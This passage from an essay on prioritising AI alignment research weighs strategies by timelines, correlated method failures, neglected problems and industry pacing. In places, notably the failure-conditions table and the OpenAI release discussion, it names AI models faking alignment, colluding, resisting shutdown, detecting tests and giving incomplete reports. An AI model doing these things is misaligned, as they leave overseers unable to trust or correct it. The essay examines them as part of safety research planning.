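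$$p = \frac{0.021 - 0.003}{0.042 - 0.0105} \approx 57\%,$$

so the foundation wins only if long timelines are more than 57% likely. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still choose differently because one expects AGI in 2028 and the other in 2045.

AI systems that do research affect this choice. Suppose they raise the chance of being ready in a short time to 0.9 for the tool and 0.15 for the foundation. The foundation's value if time is short rises to 0.0225, and the chance of long timelines above which it is the better choice falls to 40%. But the same systems may also make short timelines more likely. Someone who gave long timelines a 60% chance would have chosen the foundation before AI could help. If that help also leads them to lower their estimate to 35%, they should choose the tool.

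Small changes to the other numbers matter just as much. If the tool removed 8% of the risk instead of 5%, the foundation would be the worse choice even if long timelines were certain. It would also be the worse choice if its chance of adoption were 20% instead of 30%. Nobody can estimate these quantities that precisely, so people who confidently rank one strategy above the other are usually too sure of their guess about one of them.

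### Side effects and crowding

The formula leaves out the effect of research on AI capabilities. Suppose work on the tool also helps developers build stronger models and lowers the chance of long timelines from 50% to 45%. Both projects lose value, because both are more likely to be ready if timelines are long. The total loss is 0.0026, a tenth of the tool's original value, not counting any direct harm from the stronger models.

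It also leaves out how many people already work on each strategy. If each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount of progress, an extra person contributes in proportion to the strategy's value divided by the number of people already working on it. If long timelines are 50% likely, the tool has a higher value than the foundation, 0.026 against 0.024. But if 200 people work on the tool and 20 on the foundation, an extra person does about nine times as much good on the foundation.

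That argument applies to people who can do either job equally well. It is weaker if only a few people can contribute to the theory and most of them are already doing so. It also fails for a theory that is useless until it is complete, since doubling a very small effort may add nothing.

### Methods that fail together

Rankings usually score each strategy by itself, but developers will use several at once. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that a method's value then depends on whether it fails in the same circumstances as the others. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion when their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases, the same rate as a single method, when they always fail together.

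Even a modest overlap in the causes of failure removes most of the benefit of combining methods. In an invented example, each method has a 10% chance of failing, and half of those failures come from a cause that defeats every method. Adding a second method lowers the chance of total failure from 10% to about 5.3%, and adding another eight lowers it only to 5%.

Dung and Mai considered seven methods and seven conditions that might make them fail. The table gives their judgements for five of the methods. "Yes" means the condition could plausibly make the method fail. Representation engineering finds directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Anthropic did something similar with steering vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

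| Condition | RLHF | Feedback from AI | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers accept little extra cost | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
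| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

RLHF and feedback from AI fail under nearly the same conditions, so a company that adds one to the other gains little extra protection. The conditions under which debate and representation engineering fail overlap much less. Dung and Mai want researchers to test whether developers could combine these two methods within ordinary training, which nobody has yet shown to be possible. Scientist AI shares few weaknesses with the cheap methods, but its cost makes companies unlikely to choose it. Dung and Mai suggest that governments pay for such work, as Canada and Germany have since agreed to do for LawZero.

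The authors call their analysis "highly exploratory", and some entries look generous. They expect representation engineering to work on arbitrarily capable systems because it acts on whatever drives a model's behaviour. That assumes people can find the right direction, but Anthropic's experiments showed that some directions have much broader effects than their labels suggest. Counting the "yes" entries also doesn't measure risk, since one condition may be far more likely than another.

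Their main point holds despite these doubts. Suppose a developer's current methods all fail in the same 10% of cases. One new method fails in only 5% of cases, but always where the current methods fail too. Another fails in 30% of cases, independently of the rest. Adding the more reliable method leaves a 5% chance of disaster, while adding the less reliable one leaves 3%. Scoring the two separately would therefore put the wrong one first.

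### Whether the field picks easy problems

Researchers choose what they work on, and their choices may be biased. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compared most of his colleagues to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagined two newcomers. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate. He soon has some modest results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has produced something, though it is very hard to tell whether it will ever matter. If this happens with every newcomer, most of the field ends up working on whatever yields results.

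Wentworth thought people also avoid hard problems without quite noticing. They glimpse the central difficulty, don't see where to start, and go back to an easier question, which they justify by saying, for example, that future AI systems will deal with the rest. He blamed this on recruitment through student clubs, and wanted people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc, in a community mostly separate from the existing one.

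The 2025 survey includes both Alice's problem and Bob's. Respondents rated eliciting latent knowledge as slightly more important than debate (4.25 against 4.10) but less tractable (3.25 against 3.50), so debate finished seven places higher. This fits Wentworth's account, but each problem received ten or fewer ratings, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

A preference for tractable problems can also be sensible, as a later reviewer of Wentworth's essay pointed out. Work that has no chance of success is worth nothing in the formula above, however important the problem. Wentworth accepts that the same selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones, so his story about Alice and Bob cannot show that the field has chosen badly. He mostly assumes it has and refers readers to other essays for the argument.

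Researchers who prefer experiments have another reason to work on problems they can already test. People are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning, and without regular feedback they can spend years convincing themselves that they are making progress. Physicists can pursue ambitious theories because experiments eventually expose the wrong ones. Where experiments are out of reach, as in string theory, physicists have argued for decades about whether beautiful mathematics counts as progress. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* adds that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trial and error, often through crude tricks, and that progress in alignment will probably come the same way.

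That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because deep learning researchers were trying to make models more capable and could see from their scores when an idea failed, but a failed attempt to make a model honest may still produce excellent scores. Feedback keeps researchers from fooling themselves only about what they measure, so the choice of proxy tasks matters a great deal.

A deeper disagreement is over whether alignment has a central problem at all. Medicine and computer chess advanced mostly through many separate improvements, and alignment might do the same. Wentworth thinks such fields had already solved their hardest problem, and that AI will change so much before it becomes superintelligent that improvements to current methods won't carry over. His opponents expect AI systems to have taken over alignment research by then. Wentworth thinks people could not judge whether to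 trust that research without understanding the hard parts themselves.

His account of funding has held up less well, because large grants have since gone to the kind of slow theoretical work he expected funders to drop. Theorists can also arrange their own feedback. ARC, for example, can compare its estimates with sampling. Christiano has said that if ARC's approach is going to fail, ARC may find out within 6 to 12 months, and few groups on either side have said as clearly what would make them stop.

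### Problems that nobody notices

Wentworth complains that easy work is often useless. Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that some useful-looking work may do harm. He calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until somebody has solved it. An *illegible* problem is too obscure for that, so they might release the system with the problem unsolved.

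Wei Dai thinks that making a problem visible is almost as good as solving it. Suppose a company's leaders won't release an AI system until researchers solve a visible problem, which will take three years. A second problem, which the leaders haven't noticed, will take six, so it will be only half solved at release. If more people work on the visible problem and solve it in two years, the company releases the system sooner, with the second problem only a third solved. If someone instead persuades the leaders that the second problem is real, the company waits until year six, when both problems are solved.

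His own examples, in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), include the danger that AI will concentrate power, the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research, and the human tendency to overlook risks while trying to do good.

The argument depends on leaders waiting to release AI until visible problems are solved. One commenter doubted that they would, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If visible problems don't delay a release, solving them can't bring it forward, and there is no reason to avoid working on them.

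OpenAI's releases in late 2026 partly support Wei Dai's view. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra over problems that its own tests had made obvious, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra even though that model gave less complete reports and was more aware of being tested. Those faults are harder to explain to a customer or a board. But OpenAI delayed only one product and was still developing others, so the delay is weak evidence that leaders would halt AI development over a visible problem.

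Christiano's objection to Critch also applies here. If companies weigh safety against other qualities, solving a visible problem leads them to release a system somewhat earlier, but that system is also somewhat safer. His defence of RLHF as a step towards solving harder problems is relevant too, though Wei Dai doubts that this defence covers the least visible problems.

His advice is most useful to a researcher whose subject has just become fashionable. He reasons that the work was worth doing when nobody else took the problem seriously, and that its success is a reason to look for the next neglected problem. But most obscure problems are obscure because they don't matter, and one reader suspected that this would be true of many entries on any list of neglected problems.

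### What a slower pace would change

All these rankings take the speed of AI progress as given, but in September 2026 the heads of some leading companies began to discuss changing it. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

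The measures would help different strategies. Evaluators inside a company need good tests and ways to examine a model, so bringing them in would favour interpretability and evaluation. It would not give theorists more time, but coordination on pace would, because it makes long timelines more likely. In the worked example, raising $p$ from 40% to 65% would put the foundation ahead of the tool.

Coordination could also help a new foundation by making developers willing to adopt it. A company that accepts an alignment tax alone may lose customers to its rivals, but not if they all accept the same tax. If the foundation's chance of adoption rose from 30% to 50%, the probability of long timelines it needs would fall from 57% to 27%, a bigger drop than the one from AI research help.

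The slowdown would have to be long. In the earlier example where AI triples the speed of all research, the theory still needs 5 years and dangerous AI only 20 months, a gap of 40 months. A pause of a year or two might give plenty of time to improve monitoring but not enough to finish this theory. The kind of slowdown also matters, because limits on training larger models would let mathematicians keep using existing ones but would delay anyone who needs to experiment on more capable models.

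So far companies have promised evaluators but have not promised to slow development. A funder who expects no further commitments should lean towards tools, while one who expects binding limits should lean towards theory and new designs.

### What a portfolio should hold

A field can divide its researchers among several strategies, and the best division changes much less with beliefs about timelines than the ranking of strategies does. If, as before, each doubling of a strategy's researchers adds the same amount, in proportion to the strategy's value, then each strategy's share of researchers should also be proportional to its value. In the worked example, someone who gives long timelines a 20% chance should put about a third of the researchers on the foundation, and someone who gives them an 80% chance should put about 55% there. These two people would rank the strategies in opposite orders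 but could probably agree on how to divide the researchers.

The exact shares depend on the invented numbers, and they apply to the field as a whole, not to each researcher or funder. A mathematician who is excellent at theory and mediocre at engineering should not spend half the week on monitoring tools. A funder should consider what others are funding. Companies will probably keep improving RLHF and their own detectors, but they have less reason to want independent tests of those detectors, so an outside grant usually does more good by funding those tests.

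Shared failures are a reason to include at least one approach that doesn't depend on people reading a trained network or judging its answers. Scientist AI and formal verification are the most developed candidates, although neither has produced a general-purpose system. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping methods in reserve, in case today's training starts to produce models that resist shutdown. A reserve method is useful only if developers could switch to it quickly, so they need to test it beforehand on models of a realistic size. Starting early also takes less work, because the established method's lead is still smaller.

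Theory belongs in the portfolio mainly because it might remove a large share of the risk and because AI systems can now do more of the work. Funders could limit the danger of self-deception by paying for theory in stages, with conditions agreed in advance, as ARC's rough deadline suggests. While nobody knows which theory is right, several small groups are also safer than one large one, provided each has enough people to finish something.

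The search for unnoticed problems needs only a small part of the budget, because it requires a few people with time to think and doesn't require expensive computing. These people should be independent of the AI companies, since someone whose employer is about to release a model has a strong reason not to find another problem.
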